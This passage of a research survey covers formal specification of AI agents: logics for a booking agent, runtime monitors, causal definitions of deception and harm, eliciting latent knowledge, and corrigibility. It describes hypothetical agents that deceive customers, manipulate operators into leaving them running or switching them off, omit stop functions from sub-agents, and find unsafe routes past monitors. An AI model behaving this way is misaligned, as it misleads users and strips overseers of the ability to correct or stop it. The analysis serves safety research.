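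A narrow version already works for the booking agent. One formula from He and colleagues requires a refund amount to depend on data from an earlier lookup of the same reservation. Their verifier records which tool outputs contributed to each value. The check blocks an invented amount but not an arithmetic mistake made with the right data.

*Revision* requires the agent to stop acting on a belief once later evidence contradicts it. If a lookup shows that the passenger has not flown, but a later message from the departure gate shows that they have, the agent may no longer rely on the lookup. Evidence can also become outdated without being contradicted. Barke and Murali describe a calendar agent that checks someone's availability early in a long conversation and should check again before booking the meeting.

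*Mutual knowledge* applies when agents act together. Suppose one sub-agent plans to move a family to a later flight and another cancels the old seats. With p for "this is the plan", the rule is:

□(commit → K₁p ∧ K₂p ∧ K₁K₂p ∧ K₂K₁p)

Before going ahead, each sub-agent must know the plan and know that the other knows it. If the second sub-agent has read the plan but never acknowledged it, the first can't be sure that the second has read it, so they must not go ahead. The rule requires only two levels of knowledge, so it avoids common knowledge and the undecidability that comes with it.

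Barke and Murali also mark which properties appear in existing work on agent reliability, which are natural extensions of that work, and which are their own speculation:

| Property | Suggested logic | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticate the customer before retrieving an order | LTL | In use |
| The probability of reaching an unsafe state is at most ε | Probabilistic temporal logic | In use |
| Nothing derived from a confidential source goes to an outside recipient | Information-flow logic | In use |
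| The output does not depend on text from a source marked as possible junk | HyperLTL or similar | Natural extension |
| Before an irreversible action, the agent's belief in its justification follows from earlier plans | Epistemic logic | Between extension and speculation |
| The agent drops a belief after seeing evidence against it | Dynamic epistemic logic | Speculative |
| Cooperating sub-agents have mutual knowledge of a shared plan | Epistemic logic for several agents | Speculative |

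Their list has no property about strategies. Practitioners mostly use the logics that take less computation to check, and Dantas and colleagues likewise find that temporal logic dominates the literature on specifying agents.

### Where the atoms come from

All of these logics supply words like "always", "before" and "knows", but none supplies "consent", "harm" or "rotten food". A verifier takes the truth values of such atoms as given, so □(cancel → K consented) is only as reliable as whatever determines when "consented" is true.

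The most reliable atoms are mathematical. In the specification language of *MENTOR* (2026), a system that checks the tool calls of language-model agents, an atom consists of a tool and a true-or-false condition on the call. For example, "looked up RES123" might hold when the agent calls the lookup tool and the reservation number equals RES123. The writer has to state the condition on the reservation number explicitly, because an atom that is merely named "lookup(RES123)", with an empty condition, holds for a lookup of any reservation. An agent that looked up the wrong booking would then pass the check.

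A monitor that must approve a call before it runs can't use that call's result, so the rules in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) can refer only to the outputs of earlier calls. For example, a rule can forbid cancelling a booking that a lookup showed as flown, but it can't forbid cancellations that return an error.

For an atom like "the customer consented", developers can ask a language model to judge the trace directly or to write a small program that does. Barke and Murali write that such predicates are "now cheap to evaluate but difficult to trust". The program gives the same answer every time and people can inspect it, but it may only look for the word "yes". A model judging the trace directly can interpret "just get rid of it" in context, which such a program would miss, but it may interpret the same words differently on another run.

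Natural-language atoms also depend on context and on each other. What counts as a busy intersection depends on the time of day and the size of the town. "Rotten food" should exclude "safe to eat", and "the customer consented" should exclude "the customer refused" and arguably requires "the customer was told the fee". A verifier can't take any of this into account unless somebody writes it down. If separate classifiers evaluate "consented" and "refused", both might return true for the same rambling message, and the agent would then be both allowed and forbidden to cancel. Barke and Murali know of no well-developed formal account of how to record such connections.

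### When the vocabulary lacks a word

An atom can also be missing. The email agent described earlier could leak a password unnoticed because its log recorded only reading and sending. No formula over those two events, in any logic, can forbid the leak.

Under a permissive default, the agent may do anything the rules don't forbid, including any harm the writer fails to foresee. A restrictive default allows only what the rules list, which stops the password leak unless the agent puts the password in the reply itself.

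Catching that leak requires a vocabulary that can describe where a message's content came from. Meijer's *Guardians of the Agents* gives such a rule: data from fetched emails must not flow into the body of a message to an outside address. A similar rule for stored passwords would catch the leak, but it would also block a customer's legitimate request to forward their own login details.

Meijer also shows how the choice of default affects rules about results. A user asks an agent to delete the files foo.txt and bar.txt. The specification requires only that neither file exist afterwards, so a plan that deletes every text file on the computer is provably correct. A frame condition fixes this by requiring everything outside the request to stay unchanged. The booking agent's rule "Afterwards, RES123 is cancelled" likewise permits the agent to cancel all of the customer's other reservations, unless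 the rule also requires those to stay unchanged.

Restrictive defaults are better for actions that nobody can undo, such as cancelling the last seat on a full flight. But they can be too restrictive. Dongol notes that a monitor that denies every call trivially satisfies the definition of security against planted text. Blocking unsafe actions also doesn't guarantee safe results. Dantas and colleagues report a study in which a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both correctly and safely, because they found other unsafe routes.

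### Starting from the whole system

Sanjit Seshia and his colleagues suggest avoiding some hard-to-define atoms by specifying the whole system instead. For example, nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but engineers can require a car with automatic brakes to keep a minimum distance from any object. They can then work out what the camera software must detect, and how early, for the brakes to maintain that distance.

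The airline could treat its consent classifier the same way. Suppose the airline tolerates one unwanted final cancellation per 10,000 conversations, and finds that 5% of customers who object to a cancellation miss the 24-hour undo window. The classifier must then wrongly report consent in no more than 0.0001 / 0.05 = 0.2% of conversations, assuming that the customers it misreads are no more likely than others to miss the window. This gives the developers a measurable target without requiring them to define consent in logic.

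The method works better for the car because instruments can measure distance. The airline's top-level requirement still contains the word "unwanted". To test whether the classifier meets its 0.2% target, people have to label a sample of conversations, and they need a definition of consent or at least a shared sense of it.

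## Defining deception, harm and obedience to shutdown

An airline would like to prove that its booking agent never deceives a customer, never harms one, and stops when an operator tells it to. The logics in the previous section can express "never", but somebody still has to define the atoms, such as "deceives" and "harms". Most attempts use causal models. A causal model lists variables, the direct influences between them, and a rule for computing each variable from those that influence it. With this model, a verifier can calculate what would have happened if one variable had been different. Definitions of deception and harm both need such counterfactuals, because deception depends partly on what the agent was trying to achieve, and harm depends on how the customer would otherwise have fared.

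### When a system counts as an agent

A jammed fuel gauge misleads pilots but doesn't deceive them, because it isn't trying to do anything. A definition of deception therefore needs a test for agents. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) propose in *Discovering Agents* that an agent is a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock blocking a pipe isn't an agent by this definition, because it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider.

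Their main example is a mouse standing between two squares, with cheese on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. The floor is icy, so the mouse reaches the square it chose with probability 0.75 and slips to the other with probability 0.25. Choosing right gets it the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1), and choosing left 30%. If the experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, it starts choosing left.

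The experimenter can also find out what the mouse wants by breaking causal links. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese, the mouse stops adapting to changes in the ice. This shows that it cares about its position only as a means of getting the cheese.

An engineer could test the booking agent in the same way by swapping its tools, so that "get reservation" cancels a booking and "cancel reservation" only looks one up, and telling the agent about the swap. The agent passes if it switches tools. A fixed script would still call "get reservation" to look up bookings, and would cancel them.

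The definition gives odd results for systems that somebody else adapted. A thermostat doesn't change its behaviour if an engineer replaces the heater with a cooler, so it isn't an agent. But the thermostat together with its design process is an agent, because its designers would have built it differently for a cooler. Kenton and colleagues similarly count the training process of a typical reinforcement-learning system as an agent, but not the finished policy, which can't adapt without retraining. A language model's weights are also fixed after training, but the model can respond to changes described in its prompt.

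*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the algorithm of Kenton and colleagues can give different results depending on how the modeller draws the diagram. The algorithm needs extra variables that represent the mechanisms behind the ordinary ones. In the mouse example, it finds an agent only if the diagram includes these variables, although the diagrams with and without them describe essentially the same situation. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* instead measures how well the assumption that a system is pursuing a goal predicts its behaviour, which makes agency a matter of degree. This seems more realistic, but a verifier that must return yes or no would also need a threshold.

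### Belief and intention as patterns of behaviour

In 2023, Francis Rhys Ward, Francesca Toni, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt defined deception in causal models of games. Their definition uses a notion of belief that doesn't require looking inside the agent or listing the situations it can't tell apart. An agent believes a statement φ if it acts as though it had observed that φ is true, and would act differently if it had observed that φ is false. For example, a customer who stays at home on the day of the flight believes it has been cancelled if they would also have stayed at home after seeing the cancellation on the departures board, but would have left for the airport after seeing "on time".

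The definition also needs a notion of intention. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) starts from the idea that an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent, provided it were certain to bring about the same outcome.

For example, suppose Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys Alice's car. If he were certain to get the money anyway, he would leave the garage alone, so he intends to collect the money. If the car were certain to be destroyed anyway, he would still light the fire, so he doesn't intend to destroy the car, even if he knew the fire would destroy it.

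Sometimes no single outcome is a sufficient reason. Alice might give to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to lower her taxes, and keep her money if she could have only one of these. The full definition therefore allows a set of outcomes Y. An agent with policy π intends Y if there is an alternative policy π′ for which

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y fixed at the values it takes under π]

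and no smaller set has this property. U is the agent's utility, and E is its expected value. The last condition excludes side effects, such as the charity's newsletter, which Alice also receives. The complete version also specifies the circumstances in which the agent intends each outcome.

The inequality refers to the agent's utility, which nobody can read out of a language model. Ward and colleagues therefore add a behavioural test, in which the experimenter fixes an outcome and checks whether the agent's behaviour changes. They prove that the inequality and the test agree if the agent acts optimally after every change to its environment and changes its policy only when that strictly increases its utility.

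The test gives a sensible result for GPT-4's answers to a medical question. A user who suspected a heart attack asked about chewing aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call the emergency number and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Because its answer changed once help was certain, by this test GPT-4 had intended its first answer to get the user help.

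The same test, applied naively, fails on another conversation. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making the explosive C-4, and it did. When the user added that they already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. According to the test, GPT-4 translated the text *in order that* the user would know how to make explosives. More likely, it refused because the extra sentence made the danger more obvious. An experimenter can usually fix an outcome in a conversation only by mentioning it, and mentioning it may change the model's behaviour for other reasons.

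### A definition of deception

With these two notions, an agent S deceives an agent T about a statement φ if three conditions hold:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision.
2. T believes φ, and φ is false.
3. S does not believe φ.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) illustrates the definition with a war game. A defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows which, but its opponent doesn't. The defender either stands its ground or retreats, and the opponent sees this and then decides whether to attack. The opponent wants to attack only a weak defender. The defender gets 2 points for not being attacked, and 1 point for retreating if it is weak or standing its ground if it is strong.

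In one equilibrium, the defender always stands and the opponent attacks only if it retreats. A weak defender gets 2 points for standing, but would get only 1 for retreating. When a weak defender stands:

- The opponent believes that the defender is strong. It holds back, as it would if it had seen a strong defender, but it would attack if it had seen a weak one.
- The defender intends the opponent to hold back. If the opponent were certain to do so, a weak defender would retreat and get 3 points.
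- The defender doesn't believe that it is strong.

The defender has therefore deceived its opponent without saying anything false, and covering such cases is an advantage of the definition. In *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026) report that a game character built to deceive used misdirection rather than fabrication 95.8% of the time, so a fact-checker would miss nearly all of its deception. The definition also excuses honest mistakes. If the database contains the wrong fee, and the booking agent relies on it both to quote the fee and to calculate refunds, condition 3 fails.

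But the definition can also classify an honest agent as deceptive. Suppose the booking agent truthfully tells a customer that their flight has a 10% chance of being cancelled, and the customer buys insurance. The customer would also have bought it if they had observed that the flight would be cancelled, but not if they had observed that it would depart. By the definition, they therefore believe that the flight will be cancelled. When the flight departs, all three conditions for deception hold: the customer's belief is false, the agent intended to make the sale, and the agent didn't believe that the flight would be cancelled, since otherwise it would have rebooked the customer.

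The definition wrongly treats a sensible precaution as a belief. Starace and colleagues call this kind of belief "acceptance", meaning that the agent acts as though it were certain. The new name is more accurate, but the insurance sale still counts as deception. A possible repair is to also require that the customer would have decided differently if they had known everything the agent knew. The insurance sale would then no longer count as deception, while the war game still would. But the verifier would need a model of how customers respond to information, and such models are unreliable.

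An agent can also satisfy condition 3 through carelessness. Suppose it tells every customer that the fee is $80 without checking, and would do so whatever the real fee was. Its behaviour doesn't depend on the fee, so by the definition it doesn't believe that the fee is $80. If a customer with a $120 fee relies on the quote and cancels, as the agent intended, the agent has deceived them. An airline may be happy to forbid both this and deliberate deception, but the definition can't distinguish them.

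The condition on intention leaves a gap that matters more to customers. Suppose the agent's only goal is to keep conversations short, so it doesn't mention the fee, and customers conclude that cancelling is free. Their false belief is a side effect, like the destruction of Alice's car, so under this definition the agent hasn't deceived them.

*AI Deception* (2025), a survey, counts a signal as deceptive, regardless of intention, if it leads the receiver to form a false belief and act on it in a way that benefits the AI system. This covers the missing fee, but it also covers honest mistakes that happen to benefit the airline. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) proposes a stricter test, in which researchers must show that the system has an accurate internal picture of the facts while it misleads someone. That is closer to the everyday meaning of deception, but much harder to establish. The survey's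 definition seems the better starting point for a correctness property, because customers lose money whether or not the agent meant to mislead them.

In small games, a program can check exactly whether a policy is deceptive under Ward and colleagues' definition. Sahbane and colleagues wrote one that goes through every possible setting of the game, and used it during training to reject deceptive policies. In the war game, this produced the best honest policy, as did a simpler method that removes the agent's influence on the other player during training. They then tried both methods on a game in which the agent could score only by passing information to the other player. The agent learned nothing with the simpler method, while the checker again produced the best honest policy. But a booking agent has far too many possible conversations for a program to go through them all.

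### Asking a network what it knows

Instead of inferring the network's beliefs from its behaviour, an airline might train it to report what it knows. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) explain why this is hard in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They imagine a vault that protects a diamond. An AI predicts what the vault's camera will show after each possible sequence of actions, and carries out a sequence whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of the videos look good because a thief has replaced the diamond with a fake or tampered with the camera. To predict those videos correctly, the AI must in some sense have worked out what the thief did.

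They therefore consider adding a second output to the network, called a reporter, that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can train the reporter on easy cases in which they are confident of the answer, and hope that it will also answer correctly in hard ones. At least two kinds of reporter would do perfectly on the easy cases:

- The direct translator takes what the network has worked out and expresses it in human terms. The network might represent the contents of every point in space, for example. The translator finds the point that contains the diamond and checks whether it is inside the vault.
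- The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer.

If the thief tampers with the camera too cleverly for people to notice, the translator answers "no" and the simulator answers "yes". Both fit the training data equally well, because it contains only cases in which people get the answer right. The problem is worse if the data includes some human mistakes, because the simulator reproduces them and so scores better than the translator.

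The same problem arises if the airline trains a reporter on conversations labelled by its staff to identify whether the customer consented. The reporter may become a simulator, which predicts what staff would think after reading the transcript. If the booking agent finds a way of misleading customers that staff don't recognise, the simulator reports that those customers consented.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turn this into a theorem. They represent the agent's beliefs as its own causal model of the world. An answer is honest if it gives the most probable value according to that model, and truthful if it gives the actual value. A football referee who repeats a linesman's mistaken call because he trusts it is honest but not truthful. Under this definition, an agent that is 51% sure the customer consented is honest if it says without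 qualification that the customer did, so the airline would do better to ask for probabilities.

Friedl and colleagues prove two results about training with feedback from an evaluator who answers as well as they can:

- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the agent can learn to predict, every agent that performs optimally in all circumstances ends up simulating the evaluator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, training may produce either an honest agent or a simulator, provided that the training method doesn't favour some optimal agents over others.

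The second result depends on the proviso, so it doesn't rule out methods that look inside the network or that favour translators for some other reason. It also doesn't show how likely a simulator is. But an airline that trains only on its agent's answers can't prove that it has a translator.

The definition of honesty also assumes that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that if the agent has no variable for "consent", it is unclear what an honest answer would be. For a trained network, somebody would have to find the function that maps patterns of activity to "the customer consented" and show that it is the right one. Nobody yet knows how to do this in general, which is the main reason "report what you know" has no usable formal definition for such networks.

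In 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped for significant progress, or at least a clear sense of why the problem is hard, by the end of 2022. The theorem of Friedl and colleagues helps explain why it is hard, but they offer no solution. Experiments give some grounds for optimism that models have the relevant knowledge. According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), models can often estimate whether their answers are correct, and researchers have found directions in a network's internal activity that track whether statements are true. The paper's method is to train a model under evaluators of varying quality and tell it the quality of each, in the hope that it will later behave well when told that the evaluator is ideal. This relies on the same kind of generalisation from easy cases to hard ones that Christiano and colleagues questioned.

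ARC has moved towards explaining how networks work internally. *Returning to ARC*, by the centre's returning executive director, describes a plan to find mechanistic explanations of a network's behaviour and use them to detect misalignment. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) describes a related project in which ARC researchers estimate the probability of outputs too rare to find by sampling, so far in language models with one to four layers. One objection in the comments under *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* is that such explanations would have to cover hidden scheming, which doesn't affect the model's measured performance, while leaving out countless other details that don't affect it either. Someone back at ARC replied that the centre has much clearer answers to most of these questions in 2026 than it had in 2025, which is encouraging, but a verifier can't use any of this work yet.

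### Harm compared with what

Take two treatments for a disease from which half of all untreated patients recover:

- Treatment A cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%. Half of those recover anyway, so 80% survive.
- Treatment B cures 80% of patients and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Again, 80% survive.

A doctor who looks only at survival has no reason to prefer either treatment. But treatment A doesn't kill anyone, whereas if the allergy is unrelated to the course of the disease, half of the people treatment B kills, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered without it.

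Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, define harm in a way that captures this difference. They compare what happened with what would have happened if the agent had taken a default action instead, such as giving no treatment. For an action a with outcome y, the harm is

h(a, y) = Σ P(y* | a, y) · max(0, U(y*) − U(y))

The sum runs over every outcome y* that the default action might have had, and P(y* | a, y) is the probability of that outcome given what actually happened. U measures how well off the person is. Because of the "max", benefits to some people don't cancel out harm to others. If survival counts as 1 and death as 0, the expected harm is 0 for treatment A and 0.1 for treatment B.

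A verifier can't calculate expected harm from survival rates, however accurate they are. In a trial of either treatment, 50% of untreated patients and 80% of treated patients would survive. These figures are compatible with an expected harm of 0, if everyone who died after treatment would have died without it, and with 0.2, if they would all have survived without it. To choose between these values, the modeller has to know how the treatment works. Similarly, if two rebooking policies each get 80% of stranded passengers home, but one sometimes gives away seats that passengers already had, their success rates won't show the difference in harm.

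The modeller also has to choose the default action. Suppose a customer asks a booking agent to cancel ten minutes before free cancellation ends, and the agent ignores the request. If the default is to do nothing, the harm is zero by definition because the agent took the default action, and an agent that never does anything would count as harmless. If the default is whatever a competent clerk would do, the agent harmed the customer, but the specification must then define a competent clerk.

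A definition of harm that allowed every alternative as a default would be too strict. Richens and colleagues consider whether Alice harms Bob by not giving him her golf clubs. He would have been better off with them, so she harmed him if every alternative counts as a default. It is more natural to say that she merely failed to benefit him. Similarly, an airline doesn't harm a passenger every time its agent fails to offer a free upgrade.

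A different difficulty arises when a backup would have caused the same harm. Suppose one sub-agent wrongly cancels a customer's booking at noon, and another would have wrongly cancelled it a minute later if the first hadn't. The customer would have lost the seat either way, so the comparison with doing nothing gives a harm of zero, even though most people would still blame the first sub-agent.

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) offers a rival definition that handles such cases using actual causation, a formal account of when one event caused another. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes an outcome that is worse for them than a default level of welfare, and another action would have led to a better outcome. To find causes, the modeller can hold other events fixed as they actually happened. Here, the second sub-agent didn't cancel anything. With that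 held fixed, the customer would have kept the seat if the first sub-agent hadn't cancelled it, so the first sub-agent caused the loss.

Richens and colleagues reply that holding events fixed blames the wrong people in other cases. Suppose a soldier is drowning, an officer decides not to rescue him, and a gunman then shoots the soldier. If the officer had attempted the rescue, this gunman wouldn't have fired, but another one would have, so the soldier would have died anyway. The rival definition holds fixed the fact that the other gunman didn't fire. Under that assumption a rescue would have saved the soldier, so the officer counts as having harmed him. According to Richens and colleagues, the officer only failed to benefit the soldier, and their own definition gives a harm of zero. They can also limit the comparison to particular causal paths, which could help with the two sub-agents, but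 then the modeller has to choose the paths.

Neither definition matches intuition in every case, and both need a default that somebody has to choose. For a narrow task, that may be acceptable. The airline could stipulate that a customer's default is to keep the booking unchanged, and count any unrequested loss as harm. More broadly, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest either using a proxy for harm that is easier to measure or writing a conservative condition that is sufficient for safety but not necessary. They warn that a specification may need to be very accurate if the system optimises strongly against it, and the business-class upgrade illustrates this problem.

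### Whether every definition of harm is incomplete

Young (2025), in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, argues that no specification can ever capture harm completely. Let O be the truth about whether an action is harmful, and I what the specification says about it. The entropy H(O) measures how uncertain someone is about O beforehand, in bits. The mutual information I(O; I) measures how much of that uncertainty disappears once they know what the specification says. Young's claim is that for any ambiguous or context-dependent concept from the outside world, for which H(O) > 0,

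I(O; I) < H(O)

Young says this follows directly from the data processing inequality, which states that processing data can't add information about its source, and from the concept being external. But the inequality shows only that I(O; I) is *at most* H(O), and the two are equal whenever the specification settles every case correctly. For example, let O be whether the agent looked up a booking before cancelling it, and suppose this happens half the time. Then H(O) is 1 bit, and because the lookup rule settles every case, I(O; I) is also 1 bit. So H(O) > 0 doesn't guarantee that I(O; I) is less than H(O).

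The strict inequality holds if some uncertainty about harm remains after applying the specification. That may well be true, since people disagree about borderline cases and keep discovering new kinds of harm. But a specification that leaves such uncertainty is incomplete by definition, so the argument assumes its conclusion. To support it, someone would have to show that every possible specification leaves some uncertainty, which can't be done with information theory alone.

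Even if every specification of harm is incomplete, some may still be safe. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that the danger of an omission depends on the task, the environment and the actions available. Suppose the booking agent gets four kinds of request equally often, and only one kind is harmful. A cautious rule blocks that kind and one harmless kind. The rule blocks all the harm even though I(O; I) is only about 0.31 bits, compared with about 0.81 bits for H(O).

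Young also proposes the ratio I(O; I)/H(O) as a measure of how well aligned a system is. The cautious rule scores 0.38, but a rule that permits exactly the harmful requests and blocks all others gets the maximum score of 1, because anyone who knows what it permits can work out what is harmful. The ratio measures how informative a specification is rather than how safe it is.

Young also shows that a simplified version of checking whether an AI has interpreted its own instructions correctly is NP-complete. Engineers routinely check LTL formulas, a problem that is PSPACE-complete and therefore at least as hard, so this result is less discouraging than it sounds. Young proposes adding physical limits on speed, force and reach that work whatever the software does, as a circuit breaker does. This makes sense for robots. A booking agent has no physical force to limit, but the airline could similarly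 cap the number of cancellations per hour.

### What an agent that accepts shutdown has to do

Stopping today's booking agent is easy. An operator ends the program, and engineers can verify the code that does this without knowing the agent's goals. Stopping an agent is harder if it can disable that code, talk the operator out of using it, or start a copy of itself elsewhere. An agent with almost any goal has a reason to do these things, because it usually achieves more if it keeps running.

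Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call an agent corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it. They study the special case of a shutdown button, and ask for a utility function U with these properties:

1. U makes the agent shut down if somebody presses the button.
2. U gives the agent no reason to prevent people from pressing it.
3. U gives the agent no reason to press the button itself or cause others to press it.
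4. U makes the agent build sub-agents and successors only if they also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, the agent pursues its normal goal, with utility function U_N.

One idea is to keep the agent's normal goal and add penalties for deception and for blocking the shutdown button. Soares and colleagues reject this because the agent would still want to avoid correction. The deception penalty would only encourage it to look for ways of influencing people that the formal definition of deception doesn't cover. Given the gaps in that definition, a capable agent might well find some.

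Another idea is to use U_N if nobody presses the button, and otherwise to give the agent a fixed reward for shutting down. The size of the reward then matters. Suppose the agent's normal work is worth 100, and the operators will press the button with probability 0.5. For a cost of 5 in lost work, the agent can lower this probability to 0.1 by reassuring them, or raise it to 0.9 by alarming them. Its expected utilities are:

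| Reward for shutting down | Do neither | Reassure the operators | Alarm the operators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 86.5 | 18.5 |
| 100 | 100 | 95.5 | 99.5 |
| 200 | 150 | 105.5 | 189.5 |

If the reward for being shut down is low, the agent manipulates the operators into leaving it on. If the reward is high, the agent may misbehave on purpose so that they switch it off. It avoids both only if the reward is close to the value of its normal work. But that value changes as the agent gains or loses opportunities, so no fixed reward stays right for long.

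### Making the agent indifferent

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, proposed adjusting the reward so that the agent doesn't care which way things go. Soares and colleagues apply a variation of this to a simple model, in which the agent takes an action a₁, observes whether somebody has pressed the button, and takes a second action a₂. Let U_S be a utility function that rewards shutting down safely. The combined utility is:

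- U_N, if nobody presses the button
- U_S + f(a₁), if somebody does

The correction term is

f(a₁) = E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] − E[U_S | pressed; a₁]

The correction adds the utility the agent would have expected from its normal work and subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The correction doesn't depend on a₂, so once somebody has pressed the button, the agent chooses the action with the highest U_S, which is to shut down. Before then, its expected utility is E[U_N | not pressed; a₁] whether or not somebody will press the button. The agent therefore won't sacrifice any expected utility from its normal work merely to change the probability of a press.

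Soares and colleagues show that this construction meets the first requirement and, on one reading, the fifth. It fails the other three, for two reasons.

First, the agent has no reason to make its sub-agents obey the button. Suppose it can build a sub-agent whose normal work is worth 99 with a stop function or 100 without one. If somebody presses the button, U_S is 10 with the stop function and −1,000 without it, because the sub-agent keeps running. The correction is 99 − 10 = 89 with the stop function and 100 + 1,000 = 1,100 without it. Adding the correction to U_S gives the agent 99 with the stop function and 100 without it after a press. The agent therefore leaves the stop function out, because the correction offsets any damage the sub-agent does.

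Second, the agent plans as if nobody will ever press the button, which gives it a reason to have the button pressed when things go badly. Suppose its normal utility, U_N, is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches, it expects 5. It can also build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so E[U_N | not pressed] is 10, and the agent builds the arm. A booking agent with this utility function might arrange for its own shutdown after every bad day, or threaten to do damage so that the operators press the button.

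Soares and colleagues think the second problem may be fixable if the agent reasons about what its actions cause instead of what they are evidence for. The first problem looks harder to fix. Armstrong's own version of the technique avoids the first problem, but makes the agent act as if it had false beliefs, so it takes bad gambles. The fourth and fifth requirements are also in tension, because somebody has to decide how much normal work the agent should give up to keep its sub-agents obedient. An agent that put preserving the button above everything else might spend all its time checking that the button works.

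Even U_S is difficult to write. If the booking agent has cancelled a family's old seats but not yet booked the new ones, stopping immediately leaves the family without a flight. But if the agent is allowed to finish what it is doing first, it can delay shutdown by choosing how long to take.

### Later answers

Koen Holtman answered Soares and colleagues in a 2019 paper, *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*. Holtman adds a safety layer with a correction term to an agent that maximises utility, and proves that the agent doesn't resist when authorised people change its goals. The design also gives the agent a reason to protect key parts of the layer. The proof covers a large class of environments but excludes hostile ones, in which something may be strong enough to break the layer. It supports Holtman's defence of proving particular safety properties in the exchange with Adam Shimi, at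 least for an idealised agent in a suitable model.

Aran Nayebi claims stronger guarantees in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025). Nayebi replaces the single utility function with five, for deferring to people, keeping the switch accessible, telling the truth, having little impact and doing the task. Their weights ensure that the task can never outweigh the safety goals. This settles the conflict between the fourth and fifth requirements by ranking them. Nayebi proves that the agent defers correctly in a one-round game about an off-switch. For agents that act over many steps and create other agents, Nayebi bounds the probability of a violation, even if the agent has learned each utility function with a small average error.

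Much depends on that assumption. To learn "telling the truth" or "having little impact" with a small error, a network needs examples that people have labelled correctly, which raises the problem of the two reporters again. A small average error can also hide large errors in unusual cases, and a capable agent may have reason to cause those cases. Nayebi also proves that no algorithm can decide in general whether an agent will stay corrigible after an attacker has modified it, although certification is possible over a limited number of steps.

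*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving the agent shutdown as its only final goal. People then get useful work from it by making shutdown depend on that work. Such an agent is easier to specify, and if it escapes control, it switches itself off instead of harming anyone. However, it violates the third requirement, because it may manipulate or threaten people into pressing the button. The paper argues that this problem is not so serious, but that depends on what the agent can do to people before they press the button. For example, a booking agent could cancel every reservation in the database to make people shut it down.

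## Checking that the property says what was meant

In 1978, Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published a protocol for two people to prove their identities to each other over a computer network. About a decade later, researchers analysed it in a formal logic of belief and derived the conclusions they had hoped for. In 1995, Gavin Lowe showed that a dishonest user could use the protocol to impersonate someone else. The derivation was logically valid, but it relied on an assumption that attackers could violate, and its conclusion was weaker than many readers thought.

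### A protocol that passed its analysis

The protocol uses public-key encryption. Anyone can encrypt a message with Bob's public key, but only Bob can decrypt it. After Alice and Bob have obtained each other's public keys from a trusted server, they exchange three messages:

1. Alice sends Bob her name and a new random number, encrypted for Bob.
2. Bob returns her number together with a new random number of his own, encrypted for Alice.
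3. Alice returns Bob's number, encrypted for Bob.

Only Bob could have read Alice's number, so she concludes from the second message that she is talking to Bob. Bob likewise concludes from the third message that he is talking to Alice.

Burrows, Abadi and Needham (1989), in *A Logic of Authentication*, analysed this and several other protocols. Their logic has rules for what a participant may conclude from a message. Suppose Alice receives a message from the server that gives Bob's public key:

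- If the server's signature is on the message, Alice may believe that the server once said this.
- If she also believes that the message is fresh, meaning that nobody sent it before the current run, she may believe that the server still believes it.
- If she also trusts the server on the subject of keys, she may believe it herself.

Nothing in the server's message shows that it is fresh, so Burrows and colleagues had to assume it was. They reported this as a real weakness in the protocol, because an attacker could replay an old message whose key had since been compromised, and they suggested adding timestamps.

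To analyse the random numbers, they translated each message into a formula. Alice's last message contains only Bob's number, but its formula also states that her own number is a secret between her and Bob. They justified the addition by saying that Alice wouldn't send the message unless she believed this. They then derived that Alice and Bob know each other's public keys, that Alice believes Bob regards his number as a secret between them, and that Bob believes Alice regards her number the same way.

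Burrows and colleagues acknowledged that they studied only trustworthy participants. In *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol* (Lowe, 1995), the intruder is an ordinary user of the network, and other people may open sessions with them. If Alice opens one, the intruder can use her replies to convince Bob that he is talking to her. Alice gives away Bob's number because she thinks it belongs to her session with the intruder. The analysis had assumed from the start that this number was a secret between her and Bob, but now the intruder has it too. Alice also doesn't hold the belief that the formula for her last message ascribes to her.

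### The property that was missing

Syverson and Cervesato (2001), in *The Logic of Authentication Protocols*, describe a series of increasingly strong properties that Lowe defined in 1997. Each concerns what must be true of Alice when Bob finishes a run, apparently with her. An airline could ask for similar guarantees when a customer confirms a cancellation:

| Property | What Bob can conclude | Comparable guarantee for the booking agent |
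|---|---|---|
| Aliveness | Alice has been running the protocol | The customer has been active |
| Weak agreement | Alice has been running it, apparently with Bob | The customer was answering this agent |
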